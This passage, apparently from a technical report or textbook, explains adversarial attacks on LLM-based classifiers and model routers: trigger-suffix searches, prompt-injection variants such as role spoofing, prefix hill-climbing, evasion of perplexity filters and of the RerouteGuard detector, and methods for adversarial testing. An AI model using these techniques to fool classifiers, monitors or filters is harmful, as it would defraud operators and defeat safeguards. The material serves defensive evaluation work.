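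The search changed Jev's classification of 58 of 180 documents that it had originally classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The documents came from nine datasets, which ranged from one-line questions to patents and court decisions. Jev returns slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so Liu and colleagues queried the 58 again, and Jev misclassified 50 of them in at least six out of ten new tries. Each search used up to 2,000 queries. On emails, 2,000 queries took about two minutes and cost about ten cents. The number of changed classifications was still rising when the searches ended, so a longer search would probably have found more.

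In one long email, a seven-token suffix changed Jev's answer from "yes" with 99% probability to "no" with 77% probability. That is a shift of 5.8 in log-odds, about ten times the shift the loan applicant needed on the scorecard.

The search needed the returned probabilities. In a comparison on three emails, random changes made without using them never raised the probability of "no" above 7%. An application that shows users only the final decision therefore withholds the information this search needs.

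Hiding the probabilities is less useful if an attacker can find the suffix elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also searched for one suffix per dataset that worked on ten documents, then added it to documents the search had not used. These suffixes flipped 114 of 264 documents (43%), while a neutral note flipped none. The rate ranged from 10% for news stories and research abstracts to 67% for patents. The nine searches cost about $27 in total.

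Some suffixes also worked on other questions. By far the best of the nine came from a search on full research papers, where the question was whether the paper was about computer science. Without any further queries, it flipped the answer for 90–100% of the documents in five other datasets, including news stories with a question about sports and patents with a question about chemistry. The average over all 72 combinations of suffix and new dataset was 18%.

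A loan applicant who builds a surrogate, as described in the earlier section on black-box attacks, has to guess how the lender's scorecard works. Someone attacking an application built on Jev can instead rent the same model, write a similar question and search for a suffix that works on it. The application's rate limits don't apply to those queries, and the attacker then submits the finished suffix to the application once.

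All of these flips went from "yes" to "no". That would help a scammer if the question is whether a message looks like a scam, but not a loan applicant if the question is whether she meets the lending policy. She would need a search for flips from "no" to "yes", which Liu and colleagues didn't try. They tested only one version of Jev, on public documents rather than loan applications.

### Why the suffixes work

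The suffixes mostly stopped working when their wording changed, whereas a suffix that worked like an instruction should survive rewording because its meaning would stay the same. In a second round of tests, the original suffixes flipped 46% of the documents. Shuffling their words reduced this to zero, swapping the negative answer word for its opposite reduced it to 3%, and removing one common word that carried no request reduced it to 4%.

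The form of the question also mattered. On the five datasets with the most similar suffixes, every answer stayed correct when the question was posed as a choice between "yes" and "no" rather than as a statement to confirm. If the suffixes worked as instructions to give a certain answer, they should have affected both forms.

Many of the suffixes, however, resemble a second question, about whether the negative answer is accurate. Liu and colleagues suggest that Jev treats such a suffix as evidence about the developer's question. That explanation fits the tests, but outsiders can't see Jev's hidden states, so they can't check whether the suffix moves *h* as the explanation implies. Li and colleagues used open models, so they could inspect the hidden states. The successful strings mostly shifted the hidden state in a few shared directions, against the direction that favors "no". Li and colleagues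 caution that this pattern describes the strings that worked but doesn't prove why they worked.

### Why a second study found that injections work

Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about injections. They gave Jev three tasks with 200 artificial cases each: sending a ticket to billing, technical support or delivery; deciding whether a customer is asking to cancel a subscription; and rating the severity of a fault from 0 to 2. The attacks were meant to make Jev answer billing, "yes" and level 2, respectively, which were incorrect answers for all the original cases.

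The first number in each cell is the percentage of cases in which Jev gave the answer the attacker wanted. The second is the percentage it still got right.

| Added text | Routing | Cancellation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 |
| Context ignoring | 96.5 / 3.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 47.0 / 5.5 |
| Fake completion | 2.5 / 96.3 | 88.5 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 31.3 |
| Role spoofing | 93.5 / 5.8 | 0.0 / 100.0 | 86.7 / 0.0 |
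| Persuasive appeals | 59.3 / 38.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 56.3 |
| Jev-specific injection | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 97.2 / 0.3 |
| Universal suffix | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 97.0 / 3.0 |

Context ignoring is an instruction to disregard what came before, fake completion is a statement that the earlier task is finished, and role spoofing is an imitation of a system message. The Jev-specific injection combines a claim that the existing record is out of date with a story that supports the attacker's answer. The universal suffix is a fixed paragraph that Wang and colleagues developed on another language model, without sending any queries to Jev.

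In the severity column, context ignoring produced the answer the attacker wanted in only 47% of cases, but Jev got 5.5% right. Nearly half of the ratings were therefore wrong in some other way, which the first number alone would not show.

Wang and colleagues' examples for the cancellation task explain much of the conflict. All six texts state that the customer now wants to end the subscription, and Jev has to answer whether the customer is asking for this. If the customer wrote the text, "yes" is correct and a human support worker would say the same, so a success rate of 100% shows that Jev read the ticket correctly. "Yes" would be an error only if somebody else had inserted the text into the customer's record.

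Similar doubts apply to the Jev-specific injection on the other two tasks, because it always contains invented circumstances that support the attacker's answer. A ticket that reports a broken app and then says the real problem is an incorrect charge is a ticket about billing. If someone exaggerates a fault, they have lied, but the severity rating may be correct for the text Jev received.

The results from Liu and colleagues support this explanation. Their versions of context ignoring and fake completion demanded an answer without stating new facts, and had no effect. Liu and colleagues also excluded 320 tests from their total because the added sentence could itself count as a mention of the course. Wang and colleagues count such cases as successful attacks. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of the Wang study, that its suffix states a new request and so changes the meaning of the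 content.

But changed facts can't be the whole explanation, because Jev rejected the role-spoofing text for the cancellation task every time, even though it makes the same claim as the other texts. On routing and severity, role spoofing worked in most cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attack may fail when it conflicts with the rest of the record, but that doesn't explain why the same claim succeeded when worded differently. The studies also used different tasks and documents. A direct test would be to submit each claim and each instruction separately, have people label the altered tickets, and then compare their labels with Jev's answers.

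False claims are still dangerous when the application has better evidence than the sender's word. Wang and colleagues describe a bank that asks Jev whether to approve a $25,000 transfer to a new recipient, given the account's history and signs of fraud. Jev should ignore a customer's statement that those records are out of date, so approving the transfer because of it would be an error. Their experiments used customer requests and fault reports, so they don't measure how often Jev would make that mistake.

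Other research comes closer to real use. Liu and colleagues mention a study by Luo and co-authors, who had a language model write the attacker's text for tests on 228 real Jev applications. Liu and colleagues also describe JevAdvBench, a benchmark that began with single fixed edits and later reworded both the inputs and the answer options. Its designers need a separate review to remove edits that change the correct answer, a step the cancellation results lacked. In another study Liu and colleagues cite, adding one punctuation mark made Jev accept wrong answers when it served as a judge.

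### Defences for text

**Cleaning the input** works against text that software can read but people can't see. Converting each page to an image and reading the text back from the image removes white type on a white page. Removing special symbols and role markers can also help. When Li and colleagues excluded every attack string that contained such features, the success rate against Omni-Judge fell from 30.4% to 1.4%. Against the larger Qwen3-30B, it fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary words also worked on that model. In the tests that replaced the whole answer, one common word of agreement flipped 50% to 87% of Qwen3-30B's verdicts, depending on the dataset.

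**Separating the fields** for the question and the content seems to weaken instructions placed in the content. Liu and colleagues tested the same demand for a wrong answer in the trusted question and in the email. It lowered the probability of the correct answer by 8.4 percentage points in the question, but changed it by less than 0.3 points in the email. The triggers were also in the content field, but they still worked. Wang and colleagues recommend also separating trusted records from user text within the content, though they didn't test this and warn that it guarantees nothing by itself.

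**An untrusted-content instruction** tells the model to treat the content only as material to classify and to ignore any commands in it. Adding one to the trusted question raised the share of documents that the suffixes flipped from 46% to 59%. The number of flips fell from 42 to 7 on four datasets but rose on the other five, where nearly every document flipped. Liu and colleagues found that the instruction shared several words with the suffixes and could supply a missing part of the trigger. A developer who adds a warning should test its exact wording, because it may make the model easier to fool.

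Asking the question in two forms and sending conflicting answers to a person might catch some trigger suffixes, since many affected only one form. But an attacker can look for a suffix that works on both. On a dataset of very short questions, a search aimed at one form found a suffix that flipped 83% of the answers in that form and 80% in the other.

**Adversarial training** can help a lot, but the choice of examples matters more than their number. Li and colleagues retrained judges on 10,000 examples, half correct answers and half wrong answers or attack strings, then attacked the judges with strings from other model families. The attack success rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4% for Qwen3-30B but rose slightly for Omni-Judge, from 30.4% to 32.3%, even though the retrained Omni-Judge rejected every string of the kind it had trained on.

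Most of the training strings for Omni-Judge were of a few types. When Li and colleagues sorted them into nine types and gave each type equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%. Training on a poorly balanced selection of 50 strings raised it to 99.9%, far worse than with no training. Both of these judges still accepted all the correct answers in the test, so checking accuracy on honest cases would not have revealed the difference.

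They also tested the retrained Omni-Judge with 3,954 new strings found on two other models, and 12.3% of its verdicts flipped. A fresh search using the retrained judge's own likely tokens found no attack strings in 50 attempts. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the same kind of search had found only 35 genuine attack strings on the unprotected Omni-Judge, each of which worked on just one question. A search that uses the retrained judge's scores, like the one Liu and colleagues ran against Jev, would be a harder test.

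Operators that use Jev can't retrain it themselves. Liu and colleagues gave TypeSafe their suffixes before publication, so the company has examples to train on. The results for Omni-Judge suggest that TypeSafe would also need to train on other kinds of triggers, or the next search might find a different one.

**Limiting what the text can decide** is a defense that doesn't depend on how robust the model is. Wang and colleagues recommend checking sensitive decisions against trusted data before acting on them. The lender could go further and let the language model only assign the loan's purpose to a category, while all other inputs come from verified documents. If the most favorable category lowers *z* by 0.2, even a perfect trigger would only move the applicant from −0.8 to −1.0, a default probability of 27%, and the lender would still decline her. A support desk can't limit the text in this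 way, because it chooses a queue mostly from the customer's message.

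## How are routing decisions manipulated?

A router that sends each query to either an expensive or a cheap language model has the same weakness as a support desk, because it also decides mostly from the user's text. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) cites two models from the same company that cost $75 and $1.25 per million output tokens, so the savings from routing can be large.

### A score, a threshold and a budget

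Ong and colleagues trained their routers mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. For each query *x*, the router estimates the probability *S*(*x*) that the strong, expensive model would give a better answer than the weak, cheap one. It uses the strong model if *S*(*x*) is at least a threshold τ, and the weak one otherwise. On public benchmarks, this routing cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality.

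The threshold τ depends on the operator's budget. An operator that wants to send half of its queries to the strong model can score 1,000 past queries and set τ at the median. New queries will split evenly only if they resemble the old ones. In *Rerouting LLM Routers*, Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025) found that, even without an attack, a threshold set on Chatbot Arena queries sent about 98% of maths and multiple-choice questions to the strong model.

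They write the operator's cost policy as a condition on a whole batch of queries:

(queries sent to the strong model) / (all queries) ≤ ε.

The condition doesn't depend on the answers, so an attack can break the policy even if every answer is correct. For example, a user could put a meaningless prefix in front of an easy question to get it routed to the strong model. The model would still answer correctly, but the operator would have paid for a stronger model than the question required. An operator that monitors only answer quality would see no change or an improvement. In one set of tests by Shafran and colleagues, attacks raised the share of correct answers to school maths problems from 44–50% to 63–67%.

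### Who gains, and what it costs

Suppose an application pays $0.001 per query for the weak model and $0.01 for the strong one. If it splits 10,000 queries evenly, it pays $5 + $50 = $55. If an attack moves every query to the strong model, it pays $100, or 82% more. With an even split, an attack can at most double the bill, because half of the queries already go to the strong model. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a doubled cost in *RerouteGuard*, but they ran the weak model on their own hardware and counted it as free.

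An operator that sends only 10% of its queries to the strong model pays $19, so rerouting every query to that model would raise its bill more than fivefold. The potential loss is larger for operators that save more through routing.

One motive for the attack is to hurt the operator by raising its costs, though an attacker with only that goal could do it without a special prefix, by submitting difficult questions copied from a textbook.

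A customer who wants better answers for less money has more use for a prefix, because he wants the strong model to answer even the questions the router rates as easy. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. Suppose the application charges $0.007 per query. It makes a $15 profit on 10,000 queries when routing works and loses $30 when every query goes to the strong model. The customer pays $0.007 for an answer that would cost him $0.01 if bought directly. If he sends 5% of the application's queries, the strong model's share rises only from 50% to 52.5% and the operator's bill rises by about 4%, so the operator may not notice.

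### One prefix for every query

Shafran and colleagues looked for a prefix of ten tokens that makes any query look complex. They used hill climbing, a search that keeps a change only if it raises the score:

1. Start with ten copies of the same token.
2. Pick one position at random and try 32 random replacements there.
3. Keep the version that the router scores highest, which may be the current one.
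4. Repeat up to 100 times, but stop after 25 rounds without an improvement.

The search scores the prefix without a question attached, so the attacker can reuse the same prefix on every query. The search needs no gradients, but it needs the router's score thousands of times, so Shafran and colleagues first tested it in a white-box setting.

The targets were four routers that Ong and colleagues designed. One weights past votes by how similar their queries are to the new one. Another uses matrix factorization, which learns a list of numbers for each model and combines it with a numerical summary of the query. The other two are BERT, a small language model, and the larger Llama 3 8B, both trained to classify queries. The table gives the percentage of queries meant for the weak model that moved to the strong one, averaged over ten prefixes.

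| Router | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100 | 90 | 98 |
| Matrix factorization | 100 | 78 | 100 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama | 73 | 95 | 94 |

The prefix moved no queries from the strong model to the weak one, so a user can add it to every query without knowing which ones the router rates as easy. Ten random tokens also moved between 6% and 97% of the queries to the strong model, depending on the router and the type of question. Part of the effect therefore comes from the routers treating gibberish as difficult, and searching for a prefix makes the effect more reliable.

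A small change in the score can be enough to reroute a query. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of search against the similarity router, the scores of maths problems rose by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, yet 90% of the problems meant for the weak model were rerouted. Most of them must already have been very close to the threshold.

### Routers the attacker can't see

An attacker without access to the target can search for a prefix on a surrogate router, as in the transfer attacks on credit models. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, prefixes found on one of the four routers moved an average of 70.2% of weak-model queries to the strong model on the other three, compared with 93.9% in the white-box tests. In the cost example, this would raise the bill by 57% instead of 82%. Prefixes of 20 tokens raised the transfer rate to 81.3%. However, all four routers were trained on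 the same data, which probably helped the prefixes transfer.

The results on commercial routers varied much more. Shafran and colleagues tried 40 prefixes from the open routers on three services, using 72 open-ended questions:

- **Unify** sent about half of the unaltered questions to the strong model. The prefixes moved 79–91% of the rest, depending on the router they came from, and raised the average cost by a factor of about 1.7.
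- **NotDiamond** already sent 82% of the questions to the strong model. The prefixes moved 15–21% of the rest, which is only two or three questions, and 1–3% moved the other way.
- **OpenRouter** chose among three models and sent 96% of the questions to the cheapest. Nine of the 40 prefixes moved all of those questions to a more expensive model, which raised the cost from $0.03 to $0.25. The others had no effect.

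NotDiamond's router was already sending most questions to the more expensive model, so an attack could hardly have raised customers' bills, but the router was also saving them little. Its result therefore doesn't show that the router is hard to fool. An attacker who could compare prices on OpenRouter would only need to find one of the nine prefixes that worked. These tests date from late 2024, and the services may have changed their routers since.

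### Instructions usually fail

A user could also ask the router to treat a question as complex. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions. On the matrix-factorization router, none of them moved any queries to the strong model, and on maths problems they moved every query meant for the strong model to the weak one. On the similarity router, they moved every open-ended question meant for the weak model to the strong one, but rarely moved maths problems. On the BERT router, one instruction moved at least 98% of weak-model queries to the strong model.

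These mixed results make sense if the routers react to the kind of text they receive but don't follow its instructions. An added request changes the score, but not necessarily in the requested direction. Similarly, the typed decision model Jev ignored injected commands but gave wrong answers after certain odd suffixes. This result may not hold for general-purpose chat models used as routers, because developers train them to follow instructions.

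### Would fixed rules be safer?

Shafran and colleagues see no reason to think that rule-based routers would be more robust than learned ones. They didn't test any rule-based routers, but a simple example supports their view. If a router sends every query of more than 200 words to the strong model, a user can get a short question sent there by adding filler. Once the user has found the limit, this works every time.

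Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict this in *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*. They found that routers without training were the most robust and that deep neural network routers were the weakest, with attack success rates of up to 72.77%. But their main example of a router without training, the similarity router, relies on past votes rather than fixed rules. They also designed their white-box attack mainly for neural routers. The hill-climbing attack rerouted at least 90% of the queries that the similarity router would have sent to the weak model, so that router's advantage seems to depend on the attack.

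How easily a router can be manipulated depends more on which of its inputs the user can change than on whether it learned its rules. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information the application controls, such as the customer's account tier and the type of task. Adding a prefix to a prompt can't change the account tier. But a router that uses only such information can't separate a customer's easy questions from the hard ones, so it loses much of the cost saving.

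A *cascade* sends each query to the weak model first, then passes it to the strong one if the weak model isn't confident in its answer. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2026) describes an attack that alters an image to lower the weak model's confidence, so that the cascade uses the strong one. The operator then pays for both models, which costs more than using the strong model alone.

### Why a filter for unnatural text failed

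The prefixes from the basic search are gibberish, so a filter can flag queries with unusually high perplexity. On maths problems sent to the similarity router, a perplexity cutoff of 55 caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the ordinary ones.

Shafran and colleagues then changed the search so that it looked for the prefix *c* with the highest value of

*S*(*c*) − α · |PPL(*c*) − ρ|.

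Here PPL is the prefix's perplexity, ρ is the average perplexity of ordinary queries, and α is the weight given to the difference between them. The search therefore favours prefixes about as surprising as an ordinary query, rather than the most predictable ones, because unusually predictable text would also stand out.

With one of the new prefixes, the same cutoff caught none of the altered queries. Across ten prefixes, a randomly chosen altered maths query had about a 70% chance of having a higher perplexity than an ordinary one, where 50% would be guessing. For the other two types of question, the chance was between 50% and 55%. The attack became somewhat less effective, with the share of maths queries moved away from the weak model falling from 98% to 70% on the similarity router, but only from 100% to 98% on the matrix-factorization router.

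An attacker can also use a readable prefix instead of gibberish. Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o describe what high-scoring queries have in common and turn the description into a prefix. When Zhang and colleagues tested such prefixes on maths problems, the prefixes rerouted between 41% and 90% of the queries that would otherwise have gone to the weak model, depending on the router. A perplexity filter set to let all ordinary queries through caught none of the prefixed queries.

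### RerouteGuard and the attacker who knows about it

Zhang and colleagues also measured the reverse attack, in which someone intercepts another user's query and adds a prefix that sends it to the weak model. They used GPT-4o as the strong model, which solved 58% of the maths problems, and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, which solved 14%. The table shows the results when the attacker could see the router's scores. "Moved" is the percentage of queries originally meant for the other model that the attack redirected.

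| Router | Solved without attack | Toward strong: moved | Toward strong: solved | Toward weak: moved | Toward weak: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.0% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 74.2% | 18.1% |
| Matrix factorization | 38.0% | 99.2% | 57.6% | 94.8% | 15.1% |
| Similarity | 38.0% | 89.6% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama | 33.0% | 85.8% | 54.9% | 10.4% | 33.8% |

Making a query look easy was harder than making it look difficult. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding a prefix itself makes a query more complex, especially if the prefix contains rare words. Quality drops severely on three of the routers, but an attacker who can intercept a query could also change the question itself. Rerouting would be useful to him mainly because the user is less likely to notice it.

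Their defence, RerouteGuard, checks queries before they reach the router. It pairs each new query with four ordinary ones, and a neural network predicts whether the two queries in each pair are of the same kind. If the network predicts a mismatch in more than half of the pairs, RerouteGuard blocks the query. The check takes about 0.009 seconds. In tests with equal numbers of ordinary and altered queries, RerouteGuard classified more than 99% correctly.

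In one part of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that RerouteGuard mistakenly blocks less than 2.5% of ordinary queries on average, and in another they report less than 4%. Its accuracy was 96% on a separate set of genuinely complex questions, so it probably makes more mistakes on the questions that most need the strong model. When attacks are rare, even a 2.5% error rate can block more honest queries than attacks. If 100 of 10,000 queries carry a prefix, RerouteGuard would block about 250 honest queries to stop those 100. An operator could send suspicious queries to the weak model instead of blocking them, but that would help an attacker who wants worse answers.

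The detection figure of over 99% applies to attackers who do not try to evade RerouteGuard. The test prefixes were new but came from the same three attack methods as the training data. Zhang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, which were designed to evade the detector. In the first, the attacker saw the detector's output and penalized prefixes that were rated suspicious, but no attempt succeeded. In the second, the attacker also had access to the internals of the detector and the router, and 26–32% of weak-model queries reached the strong model, compared with 86–99% without the detector.

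RerouteGuard therefore stops most, but far from all, attacks by someone who knows exactly how it works. Its perfect result against the weaker adaptive attack is less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report only one penalty setting. They also didn't adapt the readable prefixes, reasoning that this method uses no feedback. An attacker could add feedback by having a language model reword a prefix until it gets past the detector.

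### Limiting each user's share

An operator can also enforce the cost policy without detecting an attack. Shafran and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate threshold and adjusting it to keep that user's share of strong-model queries steady. If a customer adds a prefix to every query, the threshold rises until only half of that customer's queries go to the strong model again. This would penalize an honest customer whose questions are difficult, and like any per-user limit, it fails if an attacker opens new accounts. A single limit for all users would cap the bill, but the attacker's queries would then use up strong-model calls that other customers need.

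## What does adversarial input testing show?

In adversarial input testing, an operator runs the attacks from the previous sections on its own agent before anyone else does. If a tester finds one application that a lender's agent wrongly approves, the lender knows that the weakness exists. The lender learns much less if the tester finds none, and how much it learns depends on how the tester chose the cases.

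### Setting up a test

Suppose the lender wants to know how easily someone it should refuse could get a loan. Its tester would work as follows:

1. Write down the attacker's goal, knowledge, changeable fields and query budget. Here the goal is an approval. The attacker hasn't seen the scorecard, can lie about income and time in the job but not about enquiries, and can apply up to ten times.
2. Pick applications that the agent correctly refuses when nobody has altered them.
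3. Search for feasible changes that turn each refusal into an approval.
4. Check that refusal is still the right answer for every altered application.
5. Report the success rate at each budget, together with the money the lender would lose.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) groups attackers by what they know into white-box attackers, black-box attackers who see scores, and black-box attackers who see only the final answer. A success rate means little unless the tester states which kind of attacker achieved it.

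The second step excludes applications that the agent already approves wrongly, because they need no attack. The lender can't check its refusals against repayment records, so the tester can use past borrowers who defaulted and whom the current agent would refuse. These borrowers all passed an earlier check, so their applications probably look stronger than those of most applicants the lender refuses.

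The fourth step is easy if the tester changed only what the applicant claims. If the tester changed a text, somebody who hasn't seen the agent's output should read both versions and make a decision on each.

The tester also has to find out what the agent did. Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Evaluation* that an agent's message about a refund doesn't prove that any money moved. The tester should therefore run the whole agent, including fixed rules such as the income cap, in a test environment and check its loan ledger as well as the score.

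To report results by loss, the lender can weight each scenario by its likelihood and by the damage a wrong output would do, as Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020) do in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*. They had self-driving cars in mind, for which overlooking a pedestrian on the road is worse than overlooking one beside it. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Tries | Success rate | Attempts a year | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
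|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone applicant | 1 | 3% | 400 | $8,000 | $96,000 |
| Fraud ring | 10 | 12% | 50 | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Insider who knows the model | Unlimited | 42% | 1 | $20,000 | $8,400 |

The insider succeeds most often but costs the lender least, because there is only one such attempt a year. However, the number of attempts is a guess, and it can change in response to the model. For example, a fraud ring that gets a few loans will submit more applications. The lender should therefore report the success rates alongside the expected losses.

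### What to vary

The simplest test uses values on both sides of a written limit. If the policy refuses anyone whose debts exceed half of their income, the tester submits three applications with an income of $50,000 and debts of $24,999, $25,000 and $25,001. The agent should apply the refusal rule only to the last one. Such cases catch programming errors, such as comparing debts with monthly instead of annual income. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, recommends a test like this for every policy rule, because a scan for known attacks doesn't confirm that the rules work.

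Other tests compare the outputs for two related inputs, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for either. Software engineers call these *metamorphic tests*, and two kinds are useful for a lender.

A *monotonicity* test moves a field in one direction and checks that the score doesn't move the wrong way. For example, more debt must not lower the estimated risk. The tester takes 1,000 past applications, raises the card debt in each by $500 at a time, recalculates the figures that depend on it, and checks whether the estimated risk ever falls. Suppose an applicant with no card debt has an estimated default probability of 22%, which drops to 19% once she owes $500. The model may have learned a real pattern, because people without card debt often have no credit history either. But even if its predictions are accurate on average, a refused applicant could get approved by running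 up a small debt.

An *invariance* test changes a part of the input that shouldn't affect the score. For example, the tester adds a sentence about the weather to the loan-purpose box and compares the scores. Some models, such as Jev, return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, so the tester first submits the unaltered application several times to measure this variation. If the score normally stays between 30% and 32% but drops to 24% with the extra sentence, the model has failed the test. The agent still declines the applicant at 24%, but a different sentence might lower the score enough for the agent to approve the loan.

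Metamorphic tests usually change one thing at a time, so they would miss the applicant's easiest lie about her income, which works only if she also claims an extra year in her job. An optimised search looks for such combinations, using the agent's responses to select the next input. It takes the most resources of any kind of test and is the closest to a real attack.

### Why random cases miss failures

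Altering applications at random, instead of searching for the right changes, rarely produces a wrong approval. In the earlier example with 100 inputs, moving every input by 6% of its range in the right direction was just enough to turn the applicant's refusal into an approval. If the tester picks each direction by tossing a coin, at least 99 of the 100 changes have to go the right way, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion billion billion.

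Random testing can also miss failures that occur without an attack. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured this on two simulated tasks: driving a car without hitting a wall and keeping a humanoid body on its feet. They tested five trained agents on each task. The median humanoid agent fell once in about 110,000 attempts from random starting positions. A tester would need more than 300,000 attempts, more than the agent's whole training took, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall.

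They instead trained a second network to predict which starting positions lead to a failure. The final agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the network on records of earlier, weaker versions. The search then drew many starting positions, predicted the risk of each and ran the agent only from the riskiest. It found a fall by the humanoid after a median of 33 attempts. In the driving task, it found a crash after a median of five, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The median reduction in attempts per agent was a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for driving.

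The method works only if weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one. A lender could apply it to the mistakes of its older models, but would learn little about weaknesses new to the current one.

Random testing also made it hard to choose between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, and 36 of them never fell during random testing. A lender with 36 candidate models that all passed random testing would likewise be unable to tell which was safest. The guided search quickly exposed the weak versions and selected one that was more than three times as reliable.

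*Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) compared random testing with formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a whole region of inputs at once. The researchers trained 25 small neural networks to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. Each network made about 120,000 moves in simulation without a collision. The verification program still found inputs that made the networks move into an obstacle. These inputs made up 0.05% to 0.09% of the input space it examined. When the researchers started the networks close to those inputs, 1% to 2% of runs ended in a collision.

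If the 120,000 moves had been drawn evenly from the space that the program examined, each network should have collided at least 60 times. Not every move took place next to an obstacle, but the shortfall is too large to be chance, so the simulation probably visited some parts of the space rarely or never. A lender's past applications likewise include some kinds of cases rarely or not at all.

The locations of the bad inputs also changed during training, even between versions that performed equally well. In a robot-navigation task, starting near one network's bad inputs didn't make the other networks collide more often. The transfer attacks showed that credit models trained on the same records share more weaknesses than these networks do, but a lender still can't assume that last year's test results apply to a retrained model.

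### What 3,000 clean results prove

Random testing does have one advantage, which is that it supports a statement about how often the agent fails. Let *p* be the failure rate. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 3,000 cases and a failure rate of 0.1%, this gives

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If the true rate were higher than 0.1%, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely, so the lender can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%. For a sample of *n* clean cases, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 300 cases give 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, a limit of 0.1% allows up to 100 wrong decisions a year.

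The calculation assumes that the tester drew the cases independently and at random from the applications the agent will face. If the 3,000 cases are 100 applications with 30 small variations each, the effective number of cases may be as low as 100, which raises the limit to 3%. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure. If the tester overlooks half of them, the limit doubles.

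Most importantly, the bound covers only the average failure rate on random inputs, so it doesn't limit how often an applicant who chooses her input can succeed. Suppose one in 10,000 possible applications gets a wrong approval. A test of 3,000 random cases then has a 74% chance of including none of these. An attacker who has found one can submit it repeatedly under different names and succeed every time. Uesato and colleagues state the general result that an attacker who knows which input is most likely to make the agent fail should always use that input.

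If a tester runs 3,000 attacks on randomly picked applications and none succeeds, the 0.1% limit holds only for that attack program, with those settings, on similar applications. Palia and colleagues make the general point that a red-team result is evidence about the search the testers ran, and that the failure rate depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and budget.

They also warn against the opposite mistake of treating a search's success rate as the failure rate in ordinary use. If a search turns 40% of refusals into approvals, that doesn't mean 40% of real applicants are wrongly approved. One confirmed failure with severe consequences can justify a repair, even without an estimate of how common it is.

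A tester who wants both can look harder where failures are likely and correct for this afterwards. This method is *importance sampling*, and Uesato and colleagues used it to estimate failure rates. Each failure counts with the weight

*W* = (share of such cases in real use) / (share of such cases in the test).

Suppose applicants close to the threshold make up 5% of real applications, but the tester tests 1,000 of them and 1,000 others. A failure close to the threshold gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and any other failure gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. If the tester finds 40 failures close to the threshold and none elsewhere, the estimated failure rate is 40 × 0.1/2,000 = 0.2%. Even with no failures in 1,000 tests, the failure rate among the other applicants could still be as high as 0.3%, so the tester can't ignore them completely. On the humanoid task, this approach needed 15,000 attempts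 to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

### Fixed suites and adaptive attacks

Many operators test against a fixed suite, a stored list of attacks that have worked on some model before. A suite is easy to run and helps check that an old weakness hasn't returned after an update. Passing it is weak evidence of safety, because the operator may have fixed only those cases.

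Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations in which their agents had failed during training. On the humanoid task, this usually found a failure faster than random testing did, taking a median of about 10,000 attempts. But one of the five humanoid agents no longer failed in any of the old situations, although it still failed in others. In the driving task, fewer than 20 of the old situations could still occur under the test conditions, and none of them caused a crash, so a tester who relied on replay would have passed all of the driving agents.

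An *adaptive attack* targets the particular model and defence under test, and can succeed far more often than a fixed attack. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly found success rates close to zero. In tests by Liu and colleagues, fixed instructions changed none of Jev's correct answers, but the researchers' search flipped 58 of 180. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing a credit model only against the attack it was trained on overstates its resilience.

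The length of the test also matters. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from models, learning from each response over hundreds of rounds. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed everything within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but eventually revealed everything too, so a ten-round test would have overstated its safety.

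Every defence in that study that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This result supports the filter but doesn't measure its reliability. An upper limit of 3/15,000, or 0.02%, on the failure rate would apply only if the attacks were random draws, and each attempt built on earlier ones.

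A better search might always find more successful attacks, so adaptive testing has no natural end. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works at all. A lender forecasting next year's losses needs the attack success rate after ten applications, not ten million. It can report both, and should check whether the rate is still rising when the test ends. If it is, the final figure depends more on how much the tester searched than on how well the model resists attack.

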